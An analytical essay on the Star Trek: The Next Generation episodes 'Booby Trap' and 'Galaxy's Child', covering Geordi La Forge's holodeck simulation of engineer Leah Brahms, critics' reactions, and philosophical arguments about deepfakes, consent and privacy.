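# "Galaxy's Child" (Star Trek: The Next Generation, 1991) and the ethics of simulating a real person

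## What happens in "Booby Trap" and "Galaxy's Child"?

"Galaxy's Child", which first aired on 11 March 1991, is an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American science fiction television series about the crew of a 24th-century starship, the *Enterprise*. The ship's chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, meets Dr. Leah Brahms, who led the design of its engines. She finds out that he has already worked with, and fallen for, a computer simulation of her. The simulated Leah comes from "Booby Trap", which aired on 30 October 1989 and is set about a year earlier. Susan Gibney plays both Brahms and the simulation.

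The *Enterprise* has several holodecks, rooms in which the ship's computer produces places, objects and people that a visitor can see, touch and talk to. Visitors tell the computer aloud what to make, and can save a program to run again. Women at Warp's *Love on the Holodeck* notes that characters across the franchise use the technology for entertainment, investigation, training and romance. "Booby Trap" opens with La Forge using it for a date, complete with a simulated violinist who is not based on a real person. The simulated Leah, by contrast, has the face, name and career of a living colleague whom La Forge has never met.

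### "Booby Trap"

Michael Piller, one of the episode's writers, recalled in the interview book *Captains' Logs* that an early version had the ship's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, rather than La Forge, interact with the simulation. According to the m0vie blog (2014), which relies on the same book, Picard was to fall in love with it. Memory Alpha, a fan-written encyclopedia of the franchise, quotes Piller's objection: "Picard should be on the bridge, not chatting with some woman." Piller moved the part to La Forge because "this is a story about a guy in love with his '57 Chevy", a man who fumbles around women and would live happily "if he could just marry his car". In this account, La Forge loves the engine first, and the simulated woman gives it a human form. In these remarks, Piller does not discuss what the real Brahms might think of the simulation.

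La Forge has spent days preparing the program for his date with Christy Henshaw, but she tells him that she does not like him romantically. He complains to Guinan, the bartender in the ship's lounge, that he can take apart a fusion reactor but cannot make things work with a woman.

The *Enterprise* then answers a thousand-year-old distress signal from a derelict warship and falls into the trap that killed the warship's crew. Devices hidden among the surrounding asteroids drain the ship's energy and turn it into lethal radiation. The crew has about three hours of reserves, and Picard asks La Forge to make them last longer.

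La Forge searches the design records and finds Brahms's work on the engines. To study a prototype of the engine, he has a holodeck reproduce Drafting Room 5 at the Utopia Planitia Fleet Yards, the shipyard where the *Enterprise* was built. He has not yet asked the holodeck to simulate a person.

The computer takes an offhand remark by La Forge as an instruction and adds a hologram of the engineer, Dr. Brahms, who puts a hand on his shoulder. Summaries disagree about how much of this was his doing. Lady Science's *Warped Fantasies* has La Forge recreating the engine part "along with a virtual replica of Dr. Brahms", as if he had ordered both. Memory Alpha calls the figure an accident. La Forge does too in lines from the later episode, quoted in Trekkie Feminist's *Galaxy's Child*, where he tells Guinan that the computer gave him the engine "but it also created this hologram of the designer".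 He has an obvious interest in telling it that way, but Jerz's weblog review *Booby Trap* also describes a misunderstanding by the computer, even though Jerz finds the misunderstanding implausible and La Forge "downright creepy". Jerz had no reason to excuse La Forge, so the accident is the better-supported version.

At first the figure is flat and factual. Lady Science describes it as an amalgam of Brahms's scientific papers and conference talks. Even so, its analysis gives La Forge an idea for keeping the shields up, which he reports to the captain. One of its suggestions pleases him so much that he exclaims, "Leah, you're beautiful!" In Jerz's account, he says this before the figure has any personality.

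La Forge also asks for the "inside story" on the engine, off the record. The computer replies, "Access denied. Personal logs are restricted." La Forge grumbles that here is "another woman who won't get personal with me in the holodeck". The rules aboard the *Enterprise* seem to protect Brahms's personal logs without stopping La Forge from getting her face and voice, or what he asks for next.

La Forge then has the computer look up Brahms's profile in its databases and add her personality to the figure. He does this deliberately, after the plain version has already produced a result. The summaries also disagree about what the resulting personality is like. Memory Alpha describes a "tough-as-nails" and argumentative colleague, while Lady Science describes a warm, friendly one who at once tells La Forge to call her Leah. The dialogue supports both. When the figure objects, "I'm not used to people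 questioning my judgment," La Forge snaps back that he is not used to dying. But it also massages his shoulders because it wants him to "feel good", and offers to cook him pasta.

Neither Lady Science nor Jerz reports that La Forge asks for the massage or the meal, though both would have had reason to mention it. The affection seems to come from the computer, and La Forge gladly goes along with it. When Picard calls him away, he tells the figure "Don't go away", then collects himself and has the computer save the program. After a power cut later shuts down the holodeck, he persuades Picard to restore it for an hour so he can keep simulating an escape.

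La Forge thinks of the plan that frees the ship after working with the simulated Leah on a different one. Their plan is to hand the ship over to the computer, which can react to the trap faster than any human pilot. In trial runs from the same starting conditions, this sometimes works and sometimes fails, but the simulated Leah keeps recommending it. La Forge then thinks of the opposite approach, in which the ship makes one burst of thrust, shuts down almost everything, and a person steers it out on two small thrusters. The calculated odds of success are the same for both plans. Picard takes the controls and flies the ship clear.

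La Forge goes back to the holodeck to say goodbye. The simulation of Leah tells him that they made a good team and that it is with him whenever he looks at the engine: "Every time you touch it, it's me." The line is almost a restatement of Piller's idea about a man and his car. They kiss, and La Forge ends the program without deleting it.

### "Galaxy's Child"

Maurice Hurley wrote the teleplay of "Galaxy's Child" from a story by Thomas Kartozian. According to Memory Alpha, Jeri Taylor polished the La Forge and Brahms plot and Ronald D. Moore polished the other half of the script, both without credit. The screen credits therefore don't reliably show who wrote any particular line of the quarrel or the reconciliation.

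"Galaxy's Child" begins with Picard telling La Forge that Brahms is coming aboard to study the changes he has made to her engines. Delighted, La Forge tells Guinan, "It's not every day a man comes face to face with his dream." He describes the simulated Leah as brilliant, warm and so in tune with his thinking that it would finish his sentences, but claims to expect only friendship from Brahms. Guinan remarks that everybody falls in love with a fantasy now and then, but he does not realize she means him.

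When Brahms arrives, she dispenses with a greeting and tells La Forge, "so you're the one who's fouled up my engine designs". She goes through the engine room objecting to one modification after another, and La Forge answers that things look different in the field than in a laboratory.

Over the next day, Geordi passes up three good chances to tell Leah about the holodeck. The first comes when she notices that he has realigned the engine's crystals, a change the designers had planned for the next class of ship. The idea grew out of his work with the simulated Leah. He says the credit is not all his but doesn't mention the simulation.

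He then suggests a planning meeting in his quarters, perhaps with a bite to eat, and mentions that he makes a great fungilli. Brahms says she loves fungilli. "Is that right?" says La Forge, who according to Trekkie Feminist is using inside information from the holodeck program. He changes out of uniform, picks music and struggles to explain "cozy" lighting to the computer. When Brahms asks why he needed to see her personnel file, he says it is standard procedure for guests. She admits that people find her "cold, cerebral, lacking in humour", and he assures her that they are wrong, although they met only that day. As he turns to the food, she says that it would not be appropriate to stay, and leaves.

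The next morning they are inspecting equipment in a crawlway when she admires a part he has added and urges him to write a paper on it. He proposes that they write it together, since writing is one of her strong points. Tired of such remarks, she tells him that he seems to know things about her, although they have never met. "I've studied you," he answers. "Your writings, your Starfleet file." (Starfleet is the service the ship belongs to.) Memory Alpha calls this a lie and Trekkie Feminist calls it stretching the truth. The second description fits his words better, because the simulated Leah was based on Brahms's writings and service record. But La Forge deliberately doesn't mention the simulation, which would have explained how he knows these things. Brahms understands that he is interested in her and tells him that she is married.

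La Forge complains to Guinan that Brahms is unfriendly and hates his work, and that "The Computer never even told me she was married." Guinan has little patience with him. She says the computer supplied the looks and a personality, but "you filled in the blanks" about the relationship. In her view, Brahms's only offence is failing to live up to his expectations, and he should look at her as she is. Guinan's explanation does not quite fit "Booby Trap", where the simulation gave the massage and offered dinner unprompted. It does fit the following year, during which La Forge treated the simulation's warmth as knowledge of Brahms.

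Brahms discovers the program through La Forge's carelessness. When he is called to the bridge, he sends her ahead to engineering to look at the full list of his modifications. She finds the saved program among the files, goes to Holodeck 3 and plays it. La Forge runs after her but arrives too late to stop her. According to Memory Alpha, she has watched most of the program by then, though Trekkie Feminist presumes that she has not reached the kiss.

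"I have been invaded. Violated. How dare you use me like this?" she says, and asks him how far it went. La Forge insists that it was a professional collaboration to solve a problem. That describes most of his time there, but it omits the massage and the kiss. He then accuses her of badgering him since she came aboard, though he has shown her courtesy, respect and patience, and of convicting him without a hearing. He says he is guilty only of "reaching out to you, of hoping we could connect", and of having offered her friendship. He walks out and leaves her in the holodeck.

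The ship's other crisis brings La Forge and Brahms back together. The *Enterprise* has killed a huge space-dwelling creature in self-defence, found that it was about to give birth, and cut the newborn free. The newborn mistakes the ship for its mother, attaches itself to the hull and feeds on the ship's power. With power running low and adult creatures approaching, Brahms comes to engineering and suggests "souring the milk". La Forge works out that they can do this by changing the frequency of the energy, and they adjust it step by step until the newborn lets go. Picard congratulates them on weaning the baby.

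Brahms and La Forge make up over a drink in the lounge. She tells him, "You know, I really owe you an apology," and he replies, "No, you don't. I should have told you straight out." She jokes that if he had, she would have missed the look on his face when he found her in the holodeck with her double. She says she would change nothing "Except for the way I behaved", and adds that she had arrived with preconceptions about him, a line that Lady Science quotes. He says he is glad to know "the real you". A message from her husband calls her away, leaving La Forge alone at the window.

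Memory Alpha says that in this scene Brahms apologises for her rudeness and La Forge apologises for having lied. Critics have objected that he never really apologises. These accounts differ less than they seem to. Brahms explicitly apologises for her manner. La Forge admits that he should have told her, but he doesn't say "sorry". In the dialogue that Trekkie Feminist and Lady Science quote, he expresses no regret for having the computer give the figure her personality, for the romance, for keeping the program, or for using what he learned from it to plan a dinner. He also doesn't take back what he said to her in the holodeck.

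## Does the episode take La Forge's side?

The lopsided apologies at the end of "Galaxy's Child" are central to a long argument about the episode. Its critics say that the writers side with La Forge. That is a different complaint from saying that he wronged Brahms, since writers can show a man behaving badly and make it plain that he has. The writers do fault La Forge, but mainly for fooling himself and much less for what he did to Brahms.

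### The speech and the apology

The harshest criticism comes from *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* (2012), in which the science fiction novelist Keith R.A. DeCandido gives the episode 3 out of 10. Still, he calls it "a really good episode" until partway through the fourth of its five acts, and is glad that La Forge has to face the woman behind the simulation. He also thinks Brahms asks the right questions in the holodeck, such as how far things went with the simulation and how many programs of her La Forge has. Regular viewers can be fairly sure things stopped at a kiss, but Brahms has only just met La Forge, and he has spent most of that time flirting with her.

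DeCandido thinks the episode fails when La Forge responds to Brahms by blaming her for being unkind to him instead of apologising. He thinks the rest of the plot makes this worse by vindicating La Forge and ending with Brahms forgiving him. DeCandido calls it "morally reprehensible" to reward La Forge like this. He also calls him "an unrepentant virtual rapist", a phrase that Memory Alpha and Looper's *Star Trek: The Creepy Susan Gibney Storyline That Wouldn't Fly Today* both repeat. The phrase is an exaggeration, since neither episode shows anything beyond a massage and a kiss, and DeCandido's argument about the ending doesn't depend on it.

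Lady Science reaches a similar verdict because Brahms has no chance to answer La Forge's speech, and her final words on the subject are an apology. The essay adds that the writers make her unfriendly throughout, and that even her metallic dress looks like armour. Jerz, reviewing the episode in 2020, was also surprised that La Forge got the last word. Nobody in the episode corrects La Forge's false claim that the collaboration was purely professional, and Jerz thinks the script "seems to condone" it.

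James Hunt writes in Den of Geek's *Revisiting Star Trek TNG* that the episode "has to be on Geordi's side because he's the regular character". Brahms is a guest, while viewers will see La Forge again next week. Hunt thinks LeVar Burton, who plays La Forge, adds to the problem by acting the scenes so well that La Forge's whining almost looks like a virtue.

Zack Handlen, who gave the episode a C+ in The A.V. Club, has nearly the opposite complaint. He is sure the writers mean La Forge to look misguided, but finds it overdone. He thinks viewers ought to sympathise with La Forge's mistakes, but La Forge ignores what Brahms wants until he has no other choice, and Handlen "actively disliked him for three-quarters of the episode". This makes the friendly ending hard for him to believe. He can imagine Brahms getting over her discomfort, but he isn't convinced by the hint of chemistry between them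 just before her husband calls.

In her review for TrekToday (2009), Michelle Erica Green calls Brahms "a prissy, possessive little princess" and La Forge "hopelessly immature". Even so, she thinks the difficult issues get "swept under the rug" for the sake of Starfleet and "being a good sport", and she sees a suggestion that Brahms needs softening. Her review shows that a viewer can dislike Brahms and still think the ending treats her unfairly.

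### What counts against La Forge

The best evidence that the writers don't take La Forge's side is Guinan's warning. Before the quarrel, she tells him that he invented the relationship, so viewers have reason to question his speech. They have also watched him choose the music and lighting for dinner, which gives them good reason to doubt his claim that all he offered was friendship. Viewers can hear the speech as the self-deception of a man who has been caught. On that reading, they are meant to remember the kiss and see that he is wrong.

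Some critics accept part of this. Hunt thinks the plot makes "a fairly good point" that women won't necessarily like a man because he likes them, and that this is his problem, not theirs. Juliette Harrisson, in Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation: Galaxy's Child* (2016), agrees that people build fantasy versions of one another, but thinks this story is a poor way to show it. She can't see what Brahms has to apologise for.

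The episode also presents Brahms's accusation without softening it. Harrisson enjoys the "withering disdain" with which Susan Gibney plays her. DeCandido finds her outburst "one hundred percent justified" based on what the writers put on screen.

La Forge ends the episode alone at a window, but this is weaker evidence that the writers disapprove of him. He is alone because Brahms is married, not because of his conduct. Green finds it "pathetic" that the writers let viewers believe her marriage is the only thing in his way.

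Guinan's criticism also addresses only half of what went wrong. La Forge comes to see that he misjudged Brahms, but Brahms's complaint is that he used her, and after the speech the episode returns to that only as a joke. Working together on the engines gives them a reason to like each other, but it doesn't affect whether she was right to be angry. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about the ending, even though the defence is right about Guinan.

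### The makers and the first reviews

The makers' comments, which Memory Alpha collects from interviews, are mostly about La Forge's mistake. Piller said that "reality versus fantasy was an interesting theme to explore" and called this "one of the best concepts we had all year". Rick Berman, an executive producer, said the plot was about "the fantasy woman Geordi thinks he's met, but didn't". Winrich Kolbe, the director, praised Burton's work and said that he liked the show. None of them mentions the quarrel or the apology in these brief remarks, so the remarks don't show that anyone set out to excuse La Forge, but they do suggest that Piller and Berman saw the story from his point of view.

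At least one viewer at the time took La Forge's side. Tim Lynch, then a graduate student, calls the dinner "a textbook seduction" in a 1991 review he circulated online. He cringed through the preparations, but it was "a cringe of empathy", because he had tried the same things himself and they hadn't worked. He was pleased that the writers had finally given La Forge a proper story and some recognisable human flaws, and he thought Guinan's second scene "phenomenal". He gave the episode 7 overall, and his lowest mark was a 4 for plot handling and direction. He writes that La Forge "eventually calms her down (or at least quiets her down)", so he may have noticed that Brahms never gets an answer, but he doesn't pursue the point or ask whether La Forge needed her consent.

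Handlen, too, saw himself in La Forge, and it made him harsher on the character. He writes that in college he decided he was in love with a friend, and that for five months after she turned him down he kept believing she would change her mind. He watched much of the dinner scene on mute. He wonders whether he despises La Forge a little because remembering that time makes him despise himself a little.

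Later reviewers use terms that do not appear in Lynch's review. Harrisson compares La Forge's search for personal information to "Facebook-stalking". Looper brings up deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. TV Tropes' fan-written page *YMMV / Star Trek: The Next Generation* argues that the writers meant to show puppy love going innocently wrong, but that La Forge's behaviour now looks closer to stalking and sexual harassment.

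That may be true, but one review from 1991 and a handful of later ones are too few to show how audiences in general have changed. The later viewers don't all agree. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting below DeCandido's review, defended the original simulation and thought people were being too harsh on La Forge. But he also said that La Forge "did react badly once she found out", and liked "Galaxy's Child" much less than "Booby Trap" for that reason.

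### The comparison with Barclay

The writers already knew that people might mind being simulated. "Hollow Pursuits", which aired in 1990 between the two Brahms episodes, is about Reginald Barclay, a shy engineer on La Forge's staff. He fills the holodeck with simulations of his crewmates, including one of Deanna Troi, the ship's counsellor, as a "Goddess of Empathy". His colleagues treat this as a problem, and at the end he erases nearly all of his programs. La Forge is one of the people who try to help him, but La Forge's own simulation of Brahms is still in the ship's files when she comes aboard the following year.

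Green recalls Troi's expression when she met her double, and wonders why viewers are "encouraged to find Brahms' reaction to a similar discovery to be excessive". But Barclay set out to play with his colleagues' likenesses, while La Forge was trying to save the ship and created the figure by accident. DeCandido, who had already found "Booby Trap" "totally creepy" in his 2011 review, allows that someone could argue La Forge was caught up in events. That defense covers only the first episode, because there was no emergency when La Forge planned the dinner or lost his temper with Brahms.

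Green answers her question by saying that the show expects its fans, as fellow misfits, to identify with La Forge. Hunt's point about regular characters also applies, because Barclay was new to the series and the writers were freer to embarrass him. DeCandido gives La Forge the benefit of the doubt, trusting that he went no further than the kiss, but adds that if it had been Barclay, "it might be a different story".

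### La Forge and Brahms after 1991

Brahms did not appear in the series again. In an interview with the franchise's official website, *Meet The Actress Who Almost Played Janeway* (2014), Gibney said that the producers had planned a third episode, but she was pregnant at the time. She did not say what would have happened in it. She remembered the part fondly because it let her play both a stern professional and a romantic lead, and because she thought Brahms's romance with La Forge might be the franchise's first interracial relationship since Uhura and Kirk in the original series.

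La Forge does much the same thing in a later episode, "Aquiel", when he falls for a woman through her personal logs before he meets her. DeCandido (2012), reviewing "Aquiel", notes that this makes him "two for two". He has a better excuse this time, since everyone thinks she is dead.

Later writers kept trying to make La Forge and Brahms a couple. "All Good Things...", the 1994 series finale, includes a possible future in which he has three children and a wife called Leah. Nobody gives her surname, as /Film's *The Reason Star Trek: Picard Kept Geordi's Wife Anonymous* points out, but DeCandido thinks the episode strongly implies that she is Brahms. According to DeCandido, the script of the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002) had Brahms attend a wedding as La Forge's partner, but Gibney was unavailable, so the filmmakers sat Guinan next to him instead. In the novels, John Vornholt's *Genesis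 Wave* books kill off Brahms's husband, and she and La Forge begin a relationship in David A. McIntee's *Indistinguishable from Magic*. These stories suggest that later writers saw nothing in "Galaxy's Child" that would put Brahms off him for good, though they aren't evidence of what the episode's own writers intended in 1991.

Burton has objected to La Forge's love life for years, though at first for a different reason from the critics'. Slice of SciFi's *What One Thing Would LeVar Burton Have Changed About TNG* reported that in 2012 he said he wouldn't call the romance with the simulation healthy, and wished the writers had let La Forge outgrow the stereotype of the engineer who is inept around women. TrekMovie's *LeVar Burton Wanted Geordi To Get The Girl* (2021) quotes a 2021 interview in which he called that stereotype "a tired trope". Later that year, in remarks quoted in Exclaim!'s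 *LeVar Burton Wishes Geordi La Forge Would Have Gotten Laid*, he said the white men who wrote the show had an "unconscious bias", which showed in its Black engineer never finding a partner.

If Burton is right, the writers were hardly favouring La Forge. But Burton's complaint is compatible with DeCandido's, because the writers could give La Forge a humiliating story without blaming him for it. Burton also rejects the word "incel", a label for men who resent women for not wanting them, saying that La Forge "wasn't angry". This is less convincing, because La Forge is certainly angry when he is in the holodeck with Brahms.

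By 2022 the franchise's own website was taking Brahms's side. That year the animated comedy *Star Trek: Lower Decks* brought Gibney back to voice an imaginary Brahms, created from the thoughts of an engineer called Rutherford. The website's article on the episode, *Below Deck with Lower Decks*, describes the real Brahms as "understandably furious" at La Forge's program and warns Rutherford not to do "this sort of thing". DeCandido disliked the joke, objecting in *The Cerritos kicks ass!* (2022) that the writers had revived Brahms only to make her a nerdy man's fantasy again.

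Burton returned for the third season of *Star Trek: Picard* in 2023. He told Nerdist's *LeVar and Mica Burton on Playing Father and Daughter* that he had asked Terry Matalas, who ran the show, for only one thing: "that we rehabilitate Geordi's canon, where his relationships with women are concerned". Burton called Brahms "the woman that was stalked" and said he had never believed in the marriage. Matalas gave La Forge two daughters, whose names come from the future shown in "All Good Things...", and left their mother unnamed. When fans asked who she was, he said she was "not a character you've seen before".

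## Who, if anyone, is wronged by a private simulation?

In the holodeck, Brahms tells La Forge that he has used her. By then he has done four things, and a viewer could excuse some of them and not others. He made the simulation by telling the computer to add her personality to a figure it had produced by accident. He enjoyed its affection, and he kept it on file for about a year. Then he used what he had learned from it to court Brahms, and hid from her how he knew it.

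### Using the simulation on Brahms

Courting Brahms this way is the easiest of the four to judge, because La Forge deceived her. He let her think they simply had a lot in common while she was deciding whether to have dinner in his quarters. When she asked how he knew so much about her, he answered only in part. The deception would have been just as wrong if he had got the information from one of her friends.

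A viewer commenting below DeCandido's *Star Trek* review argues by analogy that it is fine to tell someone you saw on their Facebook page that you share an interest, but manipulative to pretend you guessed it. Another commenter thinks La Forge had every right to his fantasies and no duty to tell Brahms about them, but concedes that his "deliberate lie cannot be excused". That distinction seems right. People can keep quiet about a daydream without wronging the person in it, but La Forge was using his to win Brahms over.

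None of this shows that La Forge had wronged Brahms before she came aboard. If he had deleted the program after the Enterprise escaped and never met her, it is much less obvious that she would have had reason to complain.

### The case for leaving La Forge alone

Ronald D. Moore, who polished part of the script of "Galaxy's Child", thinks a free society should place "little or no limit" on how responsible adults use a holodeck. The critic Anthony Oliveira quotes this in *A Trick of the Light* (2019) from the *Star Trek Encyclopedia*, where Moore adds that what people do in private is nobody's business, certainly not the government's.

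Moore mainly discusses what anyone may forbid, so one can agree with him and still think La Forge behaved badly, just as one can disapprove of a cruel diary without wanting the law to intervene. Oliveira also doubts that the holodeck is as private as Moore assumes. Characters in the franchise publish holodeck stories, and in *Star Trek: Voyager* the crew are upset to find themselves caricatured in one.

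In the comments on DeCandido's review, the novelist Christopher L. Bennett writes that people have romantic and sexual fantasies about people they know, and that some write them down or draw them. He sees no violation in this as long as they don't force the fantasy on its subject. He would object if someone used medical files or scans to copy a person's body exactly. But he says the computer built the simulated Leah entirely from public records and imagery, so whatever was under its clothes would have been a guess. He does fault La Forge for not deleting the program, or at least protecting it with a password, before Brahms arrived.

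Other commenters reject the comparison with fantasy. One says a figure with a physical presence is more like the effigy an obsessive fan might build. Another proposes that people license their likenesses, so that Brahms could have allowed a working consultation and ruled out a romance. Bennett calls this a good point and agrees that inventing new words and actions for a person differs from replaying a recording of them.

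A third commenter says that the violation would be "not that I found out about it, but that it was there at all". Bennett disagrees, because he thinks nobody has a right to police other people's private thoughts. But the simulated Leah was more than a thought, since it argued with La Forge, did things he hadn't asked for, and was still there a year later.

### The pervert's dilemma

Whether that difference matters morally is the subject of a puzzle about deepfake pornography that the philosopher Carl Öhman published in 2020. He calls it the "pervert's dilemma". It consists of three claims that each look plausible but are hard to hold together:

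1. It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent.
2. It is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
3. If the person can never find out about the deepfake, and nobody can ever share it, there is no morally relevant difference between making it and having the fantasy.

The conditions in the third claim rule out distress and damage to reputation, the obvious reasons to object. Öhman thinks most people would still say that the maker did something wrong. *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, is less sure. Its author knows of no deepfake that is impossible to share, and suspects that he would mind one that could not be shared less than he minds existing deepfakes.

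La Forge's program doesn't meet Öhman's conditions, because he kept it in the ship's files, where Brahms found it. That exposed her to the harms Öhman sets aside, which is enough to fault him for how he kept it. Bennett argues that if someone breaks into a protected file, the blame falls on the intruder, as it would on a thief who stabbed someone with a stolen knife. But La Forge hadn't protected the file, and Brahms wasn't an intruder, since he had sent her to look through his modifications.

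The dilemma is more useful for thinking about how La Forge made the simulation and enjoyed its company. Öhman's answer to it depends on how much of the social setting we consider. He says that a deepfake kept private is, considered by itself, no worse than a fantasy. But he argues that deepfake pornography as a social practice helps reduce women to sexual objects, while sexual fantasy in general does not. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that this is close to a familiar feminist criticism of all pornography, and that the social meaning of pornography can change.

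There is something of a pattern in *Star Trek* too, where La Forge, Barclay and a customer in a later episode all make or order affectionate copies of women they know or admire. But a pattern gives women in general a reason to object, whereas Brahms objects to what La Forge did to her in particular. Kirkpatrick (2026) raises a similar difficulty in *Deepfakes at face value*. He asks readers to imagine a sealed deepfake of a rich, white, heterosexual man, and expects most of them to think it wrongs him as well.

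### Does her likeness need her consent?

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, tries to explain the personal complaint, starting with real photographs. Agreeing to sex does not mean agreeing to be filmed, as cases of hidden cameras in holiday rentals show. Sexual images therefore require separate consent, so a sexual image could wrong someone even when no sex took place.

She then identifies two connections that can make an image "of" a particular person. People may be able to recognise the person in it, or it may have a material link to them, as a photograph does because it records light from their body. So even a blurred photograph of your feet is a photograph of you. Editing a picture doesn't remove either connection, and photographers have retouched portraits since Victorian times. Benn concludes that anyone who makes pornography from a person's likeness or photograph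 without their consent wrongs that person, even if it causes no harm.

The massage and kiss probably don't bring the simulated Leah under this rule. Benn borrows the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which something is pornography if most of its intended audience can reasonably be expected to use it as pornography. La Forge was trying to save the ship, and the computer supplied the affection. Still, Benn thinks other uses of a person's image may also need consent, such as advertising a product or illustrating a news story about obesity. She doesn't discuss romance, but a simulated love affair seems at least as personal as an advertisement.

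Räsänen (2026) argues in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. If so, the kiss adds little, and the main question is whether anyone may simulate Brahms at all. But someone could accept sex work because the performers consent to it, and think sexual deepfakes are especially bad because the people depicted haven't consented. Benn points out that sexual consent has stricter rules than other kinds. A nominated relative can agree to surgery for an unconscious patient, but nobody can agree to sex on the patient's behalf. Brahms evidently thinks intimacy matters, since she asks La Forge how far it went.

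Benn's argument also depends on how the computer produced the figure. Brahms is clearly recognisable in it, but the material link is less certain. The link holds if the computer worked from recordings of her, which would make the simulated Leah an elaborate deepfake. If it worked only from measurements and descriptions, there was no original photograph. Benn says her argument can explain what is objectionable about wholly synthetic pornography intended to be recognisable, but in a footnote to the preprint she leaves open whether the intention to depict a person is enough on its own.

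She is cautious because resemblance alone doesn't make something a depiction of a person. She cites Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it hasn't drawn him. The simulated Leah is different because the computer copied Brahms in particular, and La Forge then deliberately added her personality. That ought to make the simulation a depiction of her. Otherwise someone could avoid asking for a woman's consent by having a computer measure her face instead of photographing it.

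### Was it an invasion of privacy?

Brahms says she has been "invaded", which suggests a wrong of privacy. Benn doubts that deepfakes made from public pictures are wrong for this reason, since they reveal nothing about the person's sex life, though they may seem to intrude on it.

Kirkpatrick reaches a similar conclusion by going through the four kinds of privacy violation that the legal scholar William Prosser distinguished in 1960: intruding on someone's private affairs, publicising embarrassing facts about them, publicly presenting them in a false light, and taking their name or likeness for one's own advantage. La Forge didn't show the program to anyone, so the two kinds that involve publicity don't apply to him. The last kind fits him rather well. Kirkpatrick hesitates over it because people make many deepfakes just to harass or amuse, but La Forge got engineering help and company from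 his simulation.

Whether the simulation intruded on Brahms's privacy depends on what information the computer used. The episodes don't establish Bennett's claim that it drew only on public records. The ship's computer refused to open Brahms's personal logs, but it used a profile of her to construct the personality, and La Forge later mentions her Starfleet file. A chief engineer may have access to such a file even if the public doesn't. Even if La Forge had permission to read it, Starfleet presumably didn't keep it for creating a simulated companion.

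"Meridian", a 1994 episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, shows a much clearer invasion of privacy. A man named Tiron wants a simulation of Major Kira, an officer on the space station where the series is set. Kira refuses, but Quark, who runs the station's commercial holodecks, tries to make one anyway. According to DeCandido's review of the episode, Quark obtains a high-level clearance and uses it to take her voiceprint, retinal scan and psychological profile. Odo, the station's security chief, notices the download. Kira would rather have revenge than see Quark arrested, so she and Odo alter the program to put Quark's head on her body.

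Bennett cites the Deep Space Nine episode "Meridian" as a real violation, because Tiron paid for an exact physical copy of Kira. But Kira had also said no, and her refusal would still have counted if Quark had used only public pictures. Brahms never refused, but only because nobody asked her. La Forge had an excuse for not asking while the ship was losing power, but not during the following year or on the day she arrived.

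### Identity and authority

The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whose view Kirkpatrick discusses, offer a further account, which doesn't depend on sex or secrets. They argue that people have an interest in controlling their relationships, and therefore a right not to have others tamper with their social identity. Spreading a false image of someone without their consent violates this right. Private creation is harder to condemn, because an image nobody else sees doesn't change the person's standing with others. Story and Jenkins say it is "not obvious" that someone who makes a pornographic deepfake and keeps it to himself does anything inherently wrong.

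On this view, La Forge did Brahms no clear wrong when he made the simulation. But the reason given for the right bears on what came later. The simulation changed her relationship with La Forge before they met. He had formed an expectation a year earlier of how warm she would be, and he resented her when she wasn't.

Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks private creation is wrong in itself. He compares it to trespass. Someone who walks through your house and damages nothing still wrongs you, because you get to decide who comes in. He argues that people similarly have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice to generate new performances. Making the performance accurate does not remove the wrong. If you owe a man £50 and he forges your signature on a cheque for exactly that sum, he still wrongs you, because the payment was yours to authorise.

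He has to explain why this doesn't also forbid portraits and daydreams. He says a painter interprets a person through the painter's own skill, while a deepfake program processes data about the person's body to produce a performance that appears to be theirs. Someone who daydreams over a yearbook photograph produces nothing outside their own head.

The simulated Leah falls on the forbidden side of this line because she moves, talks and gives advice as Brahms, even if all the advice is exactly what Brahms would have said. Kirkpatrick's account therefore fits better than the others with Brahms's complaint that La Forge used her. It also prohibits much more, since even a purely technical simulation would have needed her permission. Under this account, La Forge can be responsible only for what he did with the figure after the computer created it by accident.

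Kirkpatrick objects that a deepfake attributes actions to people who never chose them, but also says that it makes no difference whether anyone is fooled. This is a weak point in the argument, because if the only viewer knows that the figure is a simulation, it is hard to see who is attributing anything to the real person. Kirkpatrick admits that there is an "intuition stalemate" over sealed deepfakes, and offers his account to people who already think such deepfakes are wrong. Brahms has a stronger claim to have been wronged than the person in a sealed deepfake, because La Forge did confuse her with the simulation and took its affection as a guide to hers.

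### Could La Forge have wronged the simulated Leah?

Eruditorum Press' *Gods and ungods*, an essay on "Booby Trap", describes the simulated Leah as "real, alive and sentient". If that is right, the simulation may have moral status, meaning that its own interests count and La Forge could have wronged it as well as Brahms. The essay argues that the figure is the spirit of the *Enterprise*, which La Forge has called on for help, and not a version of Brahms. The figure gives the ship's computer a face and keeps identifying itself with the ship.

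The essay cites two earlier episodes. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), La Forge asks the holodeck for an opponent who can defeat Data, the ship's android officer, and it produces a conscious Professor Moriarty, the villain of the Sherlock Holmes stories. In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), a Starfleet hearing rules that Data is not property and may refuse to let a scientist take him apart. So the holodeck can produce a mind, and Starfleet has accepted that an artificial being can have rights.

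Neither episode shows that the simulated Leah has a mind. Moriarty works out what he is and wants to go on existing, but the simulated Leah does nothing like that. La Forge asked for Brahms's personality, which is a smaller request than an opponent able to beat Data. The hearing was about an android, and Oliveira notes that holograms are still a labour force without rights at the end of *Voyager*, set years later. Bennett explains the figure's warmth more simply, suggesting that the holodeck, which mostly runs entertainment, may have applied a romance routine to a research task. When Brahms plays the program, the figure repeats its farewell to La Forge although he isn't there, as a recording would. The figure could still have been conscious the first time, but overall the evidence is against it.

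If the simulated Leah has no mind, no one is consenting when it shows affection. Rini and Cohen, in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), describe pornographic deepfakes that combine parts of different women into "pliable characters incapable of giving consent". The simulated Leah is a milder example, combining Brahms's face with a manner that the computer worked out.

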